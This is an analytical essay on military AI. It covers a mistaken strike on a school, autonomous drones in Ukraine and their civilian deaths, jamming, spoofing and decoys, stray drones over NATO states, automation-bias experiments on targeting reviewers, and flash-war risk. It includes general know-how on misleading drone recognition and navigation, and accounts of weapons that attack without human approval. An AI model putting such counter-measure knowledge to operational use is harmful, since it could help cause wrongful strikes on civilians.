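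The strike could certainly have been misread as deliberate. Guided missiles hit the school along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, by Amnesty's count, so from the ground the school would have looked like one of the intended targets. The United States did not correct that impression. Trump blamed Iran, and as late as June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. An early admission might not have persuaded anyone in Tehran that the strike was a mistake, but the denial removed any chance that it would.

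The strike may have put more pressure on Washington than on Tehran. In March, TribLive carried a report that the revelation of American responsibility could erode public support for the war at home, where Trump already faced questions about its purpose. Over 120 Democratic members of Congress demanded answers about the use of AI in choosing targets. Such pressure would tend to restrain a war, but the fighting was still going on in September.

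## Drones that find their own targets in the war in Ukraine

Some drones in the war in Ukraine carry no radio, so after launch their operators can't see what the drones are about to hit, correct the information they are using, or call them back. The American record of the school in Minab was wrong for about ten years, but somebody could have corrected it at any time before the military launched the missiles.

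### Why jamming favours drones without operators

Pilots usually fly small attack drones by radio, sending commands and receiving video. Many drones also need satellite signals to work out where they are. A jammer drowns out all of these signals with noise. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine a drone that stayed on fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers repeatedly cut its communications, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government.

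One way to avoid jamming is to connect the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable, but the cable's weight leaves less room for explosives and battery. The other is to let software on the drone do more of the pilot's work. Bondar's study estimates that such software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded a company that makes this kind of software, reported a similar rise for one brigade, from 20% to 80%.

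Azhnyuk has a product to sell, and Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. Even if the figures are right, they measure how often a drone reaches a target that a person has picked, not how well it would pick one itself.

### Navigating, following and choosing

A drone can navigate without satellites by photographing the ground and matching the pictures with stored images of the terrain, but bad weather can spoil the match. During a test in western Ukraine, a small drone was using images to find a parked car when light rain blurred its camera. The drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered.

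Some drones only follow a target that a pilot has chosen. The pilot marks an object on the screen while the video link works, and the drone keeps heading for it if the link fails. The Russian Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, normally does this by tracking contrast and motion without classifying the object, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026). Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model in September 2025. If such a drone attacks the wrong object, it is usually because the pilot marked the wrong one shortly before.

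A drone that chooses its own target receives only a category, such as tanks or fuel containers. It attacks whatever its software matches to that category without human approval, which makes it an autonomous weapon. The parts are cheap and widely available. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit about the size of a bar of soap, can recognise tanks, artillery, lorries and infantry from about a kilometre away. It can also recognise civilian cars, so somebody has to decide which categories a drone may attack.

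Experts disagreed until recently about whether either side was using such weapons. Bondar's study found none on the battlefield in early 2025. A year later, CSIS thought Russia had probably fielded one, the V2U, while more than a dozen developers and other specialists told Euromaidan Press, for *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that no drone yet combined all the necessary functions. One programmer interviewed for the article said the difficulty was making such a system reliable at scale, which is much harder than making one that works some of the time.

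The V2U also shows how hard it is to tell from the ground whether a drone or its operator chose a target. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as evidence that the drones selected the target themselves. But the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July still contained mobile-phone modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven in May. Only the V2Us recovered in October and November had neither a modem nor any other communications link.

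### What people fix before launch

A drone that chooses its own target still depends on people, but all their decisions come early:

- The training images. People collect and label these, perhaps months before the flight. If they include no snow, the software may fail in the first snowfall.
- The target class. People decide what counts as a target and how close a match must be before the drone attacks. A class such as "lorry" covers the army's lorries and the baker's.
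- The search area. People draw it from what they know at launch. In 20 minutes a car travelling at 50 km/h can drive almost 17 kilometres into an area that was empty.
- The time limit. It determines how long the other three have to stay true. If the two sides agree a ceasefire while the drone has half an hour left to fly, it can still attack during that half hour.

To correct any of these errors in flight, an operator has to notice it, which normally requires the drone's video, and then get a command to the drone. Jamming blocks both. Designers can also leave out the radio, as they did with the later V2U, which gives the opponent nothing to jam but leaves the operator unable to stop the attack. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz 2026), an opinion piece by a legal scholar written just before treaty talks in Geneva, points out that once a drone is jammed,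 only the inputs made before launch count in deciding who is liable.

The search area can matter more than the quality of the software because it determines the base rate, here the share of vehicles that are military, like the share of fighters in the Gaza example. Suppose a drone recognises 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. On a stretch of front with 20 military vehicles and one civilian car, it would on average find 18 correct matches and 0.05 false ones. In a town with two military vehicles and 50 civilian cars, the same software would average 1.8 correct matches and 2.5 false ones, so most matches would be wrong. A commander who moved the search area from the front to the town would therefore make the drone far more dangerous to civilians.

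### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tested autonomous drones on Russian soldiers two years earlier. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The same journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut, and says the drones cut their communications before searching for targets.

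The story comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who described the test to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The drones sent back no video, but he said people later found that they had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

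Kokhanovskyy works in the industry and had reason to know about such a test, but he also benefits if people think Ukrainian drones can do this. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, which would make officials reluctant to admit to such a test. But Bondar said in 2025 that Ukraine had no rules limiting military AI. The prohibition may be newer or may be a policy without legal force.

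If the account is accurate, the choice of search area mattered most, because the drones were instructed to destroy everything in it. How well the software could distinguish a soldier from a civilian was therefore irrelevant. The only safeguard for anyone other than Russian combatants was the belief that no such people were there. A medic, a soldier trying to surrender or a resident who had stayed behind would also have been a target, and nobody who could have intervened was watching.

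There is no sign that the test escalated the war. Drones were already killing soldiers on that front, and the Russians had no obvious way of knowing that no pilot had chosen these two as targets.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence, which Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators took from the wreckage of this drone and others like it.

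The drone was a Molniya, the model that normally follows a target its pilot has marked. This one had a camera but no antenna, and none of the roughly six drones in its group was transmitting. It carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted the computer, so investigators could examine the stored terrain images and the code, which showed what kinds of object the system had learned to attack. An operator had apparently sent the drone to a particular petrol station to find the propane tanks by itself.

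It never reached them. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded nearby.

The evidence is stronger than for the test near Bakhmut because it includes hardware. Nvidia confirmed that the reporters' photographs showed its computer, but the photographs are of two other drones. The findings about the drone that killed the three people come from officials in Ukraine, which is a party to the war. A missing antenna alone would show only that nobody was steering, since a drone can also fly blindly to fixed coordinates. The evidence that the drone chose its target comes from the code. Because the drone crashed on the way, it is hard to know whether it had already picked out a tank.

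The software's choice of target probably did not cause these deaths, although people have described them as the work of a machine that made its own decision. The operators chose a petrol station in a city, and the drone hit a building instead. If it had flown perfectly and struck the propane, the explosion might well have killed more people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, given that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". That is a fair question about a drone sent to roam a large area, but here the operators had also selected the place, and they could easily have foreseen that people would be at a petrol station.

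Investigators were lucky that the computer on the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, because it contained a record of what the drone's makers had put in. Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous drones may leave no video or operator's log, which makes violations easy to deny. Ukrainian developers encrypt their software so that Russia can't copy it, but the encryption would also hide the inputs from anyone investigating a Ukrainian mistake.

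Any effect on the war is also hard to find. Zaporizhzhia was under air-raid alert about 90% of the time that month, according to OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, and Russian glide bombs hit it daily. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones on the city since May. Ukraine was running its own tests in Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, but no one has reported deaths from those tests. Each side's tests give the other a reason to continue, but they would do so even if the drone had flown over the building without hitting it.

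### Why many Ukrainian makers keep a person in the loop

Several Ukrainian developers could build a drone that attacks without approval but have chosen not to, mostly for practical reasons. Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that every branch of the military she had spoken to wanted a person to be able to intervene because the software still produced too many false positives. In one case, it misidentified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but those who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave the decision to a machine.

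Part of the problem is that most of Ukraine's enormous amount of drone footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. Software trained on this footage can tell a tank from a person, but Bondar said in 2025 that it could not reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Andriy Chulyk, who co-founded the drone company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his firm was not pursuing full autonomy. He said Tesla had spent ten years and colossal resources on self-driving cars and still had not made one that people could be sure of.

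According to an officer in Ukraine's drone forces who spoke to Euromaidan Press, AI-assisted drones also regularly failed to detect targets that good pilots could see. The founder of a German company said that its model could identify Russian vehicles with over 80% certainty. Such a score measures how strongly the software favours an answer, and cannot be taken to mean that the software is right 80% of the time unless somebody has checked its answers against known vehicles.

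One argument for autonomy is Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. Estimates usually put Russia's manpower advantage at about three to one, and autonomy could let one person send out many drones at once. It could also let operators stay further from the front, where they would be less exposed to Rubicon, a Russian unit that specialises in killing drone operators. Azhnyuk, still the best-known advocate, told ukrainesarmsmonitor that a fully autonomous drone "will be like a grenade", a precise weapon that any soldier with basic skills could use under heavy jamming.

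A drone that searches for its own targets is like a grenade or an artillery shell in that nobody can recall it, and a drone that attacks only vehicles may do less harm than a barrage across the same field. But a grenade explodes within seconds, close to where the soldier threw it, while a searching drone may attack many minutes later and kilometres away, at a spot its user has never seen. The comparison works best for a short flight over a small area where the user has good reason to think there are no civilians, and it hardly applies to a city.

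Autonomy also seems easier to defend for interceptors, the small drones that Ukraine uses against Russia's Shahed attack drones. Shaheds now manoeuvre to avoid them, and software can react faster than a pilot whose link to the drone lags. There are no bystanders in the sky over a village at night, but there may be friendly aircraft, like those that Patriot batteries shot down in Iraq. Autonomy seems hardest to defend for long-range strike drones, which spend so long over Russian towns that the Kyiv Independent saw no chance of Ukraine soon letting them choose targets.

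### Decoys and false positions

An opponent can also mislead a drone deliberately. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery for drones to mistake for real targets. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, the Russians repainted their bombers and laid tyres on them so that drones would be less likely to recognise the aircraft from stored images.

It is not clear whether software is easier to fool than people. Bondar's study lists decoys among the main obstacles to automatic recognition, but it also says that AI can detect some decoys that deceive the human eye. That advantage may last only until the opponent builds a decoy that the training images don't include. If developers train the software on public pictures, the opponent can also publish misleading ones. The Russian company Kronshtadt offers a system that retrains drones' software only on images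 from the customer's own drones. This keeps out planted pictures, but the software could still be trained on images of a decoy that the customer's drones have filmed and nobody has recognised.

Most decoys only waste the enemy's drones, which does not escalate the war. They become dangerous when they draw an attack onto people who would otherwise have been left alone, as with the plywood launchers beside the clinic in the earlier example. A pilot who sees the clinic's sign may hold off, but a drone built to find launchers will not take the sign into account unless somebody trained it to recognise one.

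A false navigation signal gives a drone a plausible but wrong position, whereas jamming leaves it with no position, which its software can detect. If a drone flying north along a border calculates that it is 20 kilometres east of its true position, it will turn west to get back on its route and may end up 20 kilometres inside the neighbouring country, while its software reports no fault.

The remedy, as with the missile warnings of 1979, is an independent source of information. A drone that also compares the ground with stored images can detect when its satellite position disagrees with the position it works out from the images. Autonomy may make a weapon safer in this case, because a drone that navigates by terrain doesn't need a satellite signal that an opponent could falsify. But over water, fog or fresh snow, it may have little to compare with the images.

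### Stray drones over NATO countries

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down several, and nobody died. Many of the drones were Gerberas, cheap models that Russia often uses as decoys to draw fire from Ukrainian air defences.

Poland's government called the incursion deliberate, and many of its allies agreed. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland. Belarus, Russia's ally, said that jamming had thrown the drones off course and that it had warned the Poles. President Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, but the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, rejected that.

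The number of drones was the main argument for intent, but it alone doesn't prove intent, because a single false signal or wrong route file can misdirect a whole group. The argument would be convincing if each drone had strayed for a separate reason, since one might get lost but hardly 20. Still, Russia might have wanted to test NATO's defences while keeping the excuse of an accident.

Ukrainian drones have since strayed in groups into Estonia, which Ukraine had no wish to attack. They entered Estonian airspace 39 times in 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), and six came down there. One hit the chimney of a power station. The 39 entries fell on 12 days, but would have fallen on about 36 if they had been scattered at random between late March and late November. Part of the clustering must come from which nights Ukraine chose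 to attack north-western Russia, but it also fits a shared cause such as a bad route or interference.

Ukraine told Estonia that it had not deliberately routed drones through Estonian airspace, and the Estonians found no evidence in the surviving parts that it had. Estonia's defence minister said the possible causes included mistakes in setting the routes and the effects of Russian countermeasures. The input error may therefore have been Ukraine's own or induced by Russia, and the Estonians could not tell which, even with the wreckage. The Estonian cases make it harder to dismiss the explanation that the drones over Poland strayed by accident, but they don't prove it.

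No NATO country has responded to a drone incursion by attacking Russia or Ukraine. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which covers threats to a member's security, but did not invoke Article 5, the mutual-defence clause. NATO then sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern members. In 2026, shooting at stray drones became fairly routine. A Romanian aircraft destroyed one over Estonia in May, and Romanian F-16s shot down three over Romania within three days in July. *Russian hybrid attacks ramp up across Europe* (Nerozzi, 2026) reports that in September NATO jets shot down a Russian drone over Lithuania that turned out to carry explosives.

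The night in Poland escalated the conflict a little by RAND's definition, because allied aircraft fired on Russian drones over NATO territory and both the Poles and their allies regarded that as significant. It did not draw NATO into the war. Governments could show restraint because hardly anyone was hurt and because a country can shoot down a drone over its own territory without knowing where it came from, although it must know that before it retaliates. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that Latvia sent up an interceptor drone after an intruder on 27 November 2026 and still could not establish the intruder's origin.

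The risk also depends on who owns a stray drone. Estonia supports Ukraine and has no reason to treat a lost Ukrainian drone as an attack. The greater danger there is that Russia might conclude that Estonia was letting the drones through, and Ukraine's assurance to Estonia does little to persuade Moscow. Estonia's forces also have to assess these alarms quickly. At about 2 a.m. on 1 September, they detected around a dozen drones near the border, according to Myronyshena (2026), in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*. When one headed for the city of Narva, they activated air defences and scrambled Turkish fighters. The drone turned back, and the fighters did not fire.

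Nobody has reported that any of these stray drones could choose its own target. A lost drone heading for fixed coordinates will usually crash in a field or a lake, but one searching for fuel tanks could find some in Narva, because they look much like those across the border in Russia. Its makers can program it not to attack outside a set area, but that limit depends on the drone's position reading being correct. If a false signal carries the drone into the wrong country, the same signal will make the limit fail.

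## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's wrong advice

A person who must approve each attack can stop a wrong one only by noticing that it is wrong. Researchers test whether people notice by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. The researchers know the right answers, so they can measure error rates that outsiders cannot establish for Gaza or Iran. These experiments can show how a wrong input gets past a reviewer, but not whether the resulting strike would escalate a war, because they include no enemy who responds.

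Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the system gave no alert, as some staff apparently did with the outdated file on the school in Minab. The experiments deal almost entirely with wrong advice.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell their own side's military aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten rounds in which to identify a partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the recommendation was right.

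Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, how much people relied on it varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least background changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a little more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

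These figures count switches to both right and wrong advice, so they measure reliance rather than error. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given them 2.5.

### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which participants could not check the advice they received. They played the operator of an armed drone and saw eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

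The experimenters had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong. Even so, when the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their answers 58% of the time, and the 423 in the second, which ran online, did so 67% of the time. The robot disagreed at random, and participants' first answers were usually right, so its disagreements were usually wrong. In the first experiment, accuracy fell from 72% before the advice to 54% when the robot disagreed, and in the second it fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than random guessing.

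People who reversed their answers had initially been less sure of them. In the second experiment, participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting.

### Cadets and soldiers

Military participants have done better. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against visible features of the aircraft. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an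 estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but say they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

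In an Australian experiment, whether AI advice was correct, incorrect or absent made no statistically significant difference to how often trainee officers decided correctly whether to shoot. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainees control a simulated remote weapon with a mouse. In each of 12 short clips, a stranger appeared carrying a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera. The advice came from labels imitating AI software. The trainees knew that the labels might be wrong and could see the stranger for themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

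The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of its researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

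Shereshevsky's study is the best evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically approve whatever a machine proposes. But it reports how willing people were to approve strikes, not whether they could tell wrong targets from right ones. Someone who distrusts every machine proposal equally will reject correct ones along with wrong ones.

### What a review is worth

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers who have ten minutes for each target catch 80% of the wrong ones, so ten wrong strikes go ahead. Reviewers who have 20 seconds catch 20%, so 40 go ahead. These catch rates are invented. The slow review takes about 167 hours and the fast one less than six. The slow review prevents 30 more wrong strikes, with a little over five hours of extra work for each.

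Testing whether reviewers can tell wrong proposals from sound ones requires comparing how often they reject each kind. The share of wrong proposals caught does not by itself show that reviewers are paying attention, because a reviewer who rejected every fifth proposal without reading it would also catch about 20% of the wrong ones, along with 190 of the 950 sound ones.

### Why people miss errors

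Time pressure makes people rely on advice more, though perhaps only slightly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how much weight 28 participants in a pathology experiment gave to AI advice, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). Time pressure raised the average from 0.48 to 0.54, a small change compared with the drop from 80% to 20% in the invented example. For a reviewer with 20 seconds, having no time to open another file or telephone anyone is probably a bigger problem than relying more on the advice.

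People also defer more when advice is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The military experiments fit this pattern. Holbrook and colleagues' participants could check the robot's advice only against a fading memory, and most deferred to it. The Australian trainees could see whether the stranger had a rifle, and wrong labels had little effect on them. The two groups differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

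A recommendation can also seem like new evidence when it only repackages data the reviewer already has. A Patriot crew may have made a similar mistake by counting one unanswered radio challenge twice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate. In targeting, admitting that you don't know what a building is may prevent a wrong strike. Language models' fluent writing could make this problem worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that tested this directly.

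People may feel less guilt over a decision, and so take less care, when they can share the blame with the software or the chain of command. Dobos and colleagues describe this as "moral buffering". It is still mostly theory, since the military experiments tested people one at a time, but it could cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Two people who each independently catch half of the wrong targets will together catch 75%. If each relies on the other and catches only 29%, the pair will catch about half, no more than one careful person would alone.

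Finally, people become less attentive after a long run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

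Ten good suggestions were enough to build that much trust, and a targeting system might give thousands. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Better software can therefore prevent fewer wrong strikes than expected. If an upgrade cuts the wrong targets in the invented example from 50 to 25, but reviewers relax and catch 60% of them instead of 80%, ten wrong strikes go ahead, the same number as before.

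### Rejecting sound advice

People can also reject advice they would do better to follow, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, participants overrode it in about 30% of trials, and the AI had been right in roughly two-thirds of those. Participants' final answers were correct 62% of the time with the simplest display and 67% with the richest, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time.

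Aversion to a machine's advice can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. Rejecting sound advice will do more harm as software improves. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the best of several AI tools produced tactical plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors.

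It is less clear how common aversion is among soldiers. Kahn and colleagues put it at about 45% of trials for both cadets and the public, far above their figures for automation bias. But the AI was right in only about half of all trials, so a 45% rate would mean people rejected nearly nine in ten of its correct recommendations. The count almost certainly includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

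### Which remedies work

The main evidence for training comes from the West Point cadets, who knew more about AI than the public and followed wrong advice less than half as often. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could backfire by making beginners confident without teaching them when to doubt the machine. But neither study randomly assigned people to learn about AI, so both results could reflect other differences between the groups.

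A warning that the software may be wrong is easy to give, but it seems to help only people who have another source of information. Holbrook and colleagues' robot gave such a warning, and most participants followed its advice anyway. The Australian trainees also received one, which may be part of why they ignored the labels.

In the aircraft task, participants read either that their adviser had been extensively tested or that it was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser, while the matched public sample treated the two almost the same. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had read, but the description did not indicate accuracy, because the experimenters had chosen right and wrong advice at random in both cases. A reliability label can therefore mislead people who take it seriously, for instance if the armed forces tested the software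 in a different country or season from the one in which they use it. The experiment did not test a more specific warning, such as a display of how uncertain the software was about a particular target.

Giving reviewers more information doesn't necessarily help them either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants with the simplest display rejected 44% of wrong advice and 32% of right advice. With the richest display, they rejected 35% and 23%. The gap stayed at about 12 percentage points, so the richer display made people more compliant but no better at telling right advice from wrong. This casts some doubt on the Israeli finding that more detail made personnel more willing to act on the software's information, since greater willingness is an improvement only if the information is right.

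Requiring a second source is probably the most promising remedy, but none of the military experiments tested such a requirement. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the most effective designs get people to question the output and verify it independently. A second AI may not be enough, particularly if it was trained on the same data as the first. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with several AI advisers, treats agreement among them as a possible source of pressure to conform.

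Another common proposal is to have reviewers decide before they see the advice. Participants in the aircraft and drone tasks all did this, and in the drone task most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed. No comparison group saw the advice first, so deciding first may have helped a little, but it was clearly not enough. It does create a record of the reviewer's first answer, and an armed force could require a further check whenever a reviewer changes a "no" to a "yes". Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals, so the result may not carry over to military decisions.

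### From students and online panels to combat staff

Online panels probably exaggerate how often trained staff would follow wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn's later study with the cadets found a large difference between the public and military personnel on the aircraft task, although they had argued in 2023 that there was no reason to expect one. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared trained tutors with an online panel on teaching decisions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, the panel was wrong 76% of the time. Expertise helped the tutors, as it did the radiologists, but they were still wrong 66% of the time.

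Combat staff also work under conditions that could make them less careful than any of these participants. Each participant made at most a few dozen decisions, with no superior demanding more targets. Combat staff may be exhausted after weeks of reviewing proposals that nearly always looked right. Participants also knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious.

The evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes make people more careful. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people with money at stake were more willing to withhold an answer and less inclined to ask for AI advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer over high-stakes decisions but tended to defer more to wrong advice.

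Cadets are not combat staff either, and there is little evidence about how more senior officers behave. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI, but did not test whether they caught its errors.

Institutions can also override individual judgement. Kahn and colleagues, who doubt reports that reviews in Gaza took only seconds, warn that procedures may require personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. A sceptical reviewer would then approve the same wrong targets as a trusting one. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) adds that software can narrow the options long before a commander knows there is a choice, whereas participants in the experiments could see the advice they were judging.

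The cadets' low error rate comes from rounds in which they could see the aircraft's identifying features. Staff reviewing the Minab target had a file that listed a school as a naval base. However attentive they were, they had nothing to compare the file with unless they consulted other sources.

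## War games with people, and the India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025

War games include an enemy who can hit back, which the experiments on wrong advice did not, although researchers often script that enemy's moves. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the war-gaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, said in an interview with the institution that a war game has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Such games let researchers watch people handle a simulated crisis between nuclear powers. The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 were a real crisis of this kind and offer a rough check on the games.

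### A war too fast for leaders

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons and now works at CNAS, fears a "flash war", in which opposing automated forces react to each other faster than leaders can intervene. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argues that if one side's software responds in seconds, the other feels pressure to automate too, even if both would rather keep people in charge. Neither side is likely to show the other its software, so nobody can test beforehand how the two will interact.

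One wrong input could start such a war. Suppose two warships face each other with their defences on automatic, and the software on one misclassifies a patrol boat's sharp turn as an attack and fires. The software on the other ship detects the fire and shoots back, and the first ship then detects real fire too. After the first false reading, every sensor reports accurately, so within seconds checking the data would no longer stop the fighting.

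In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Scharre said it might take several decades before war moves too fast for people to keep up.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre's model for a flash war is the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 9% within minutes and regained most of the loss in less than an hour. An investor had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the value of leading American shares. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Other traders' programs bought and sold the same contracts at high speed, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, as instructed, even as the price fell. A sale that would normally have taken several hours took about 20 minutes.

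The fall in the futures ended after the exchange's safety system automatically stopped trading in them for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Prices steadied when trading resumed, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes as the market rose. The pause worked because it gave other traders time to reconsider, even though nobody had corrected the algorithm's instructions. Regulators then introduced "circuit breakers" for individual shares, which stop trading for five minutes if a price has moved 10% in the previous five, as *SEC, CFTC Issues Report on May 6, 2010* (2010) describes.

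Others dispute the regulators' account of what caused the crash. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) notes that American prosecutors later charged a London trader with using software to manipulate the market. If the trader helped to cause the crash, other traders' programs were reacting partly to planted signals.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Rival armed forces, like rival traders, would exploit any predictable reaction they found in the other side's software. A market regulator can halt trading for everybody, but in war, as Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". Nor can anyone undo a missile strike the way an exchange cancels trades made at absurd prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that states agree to share information about military systems that use machine learning, on the model of a Cold War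 agreement about incidents at sea. This could make an accident easier to explain afterwards, but it would not stop the fighting.

A flash war would be worse than a flash crash because it would have no referee. It is also less likely, because ships, aircraft and missiles have to travel, while a trade is complete almost as soon as a program decides on it.

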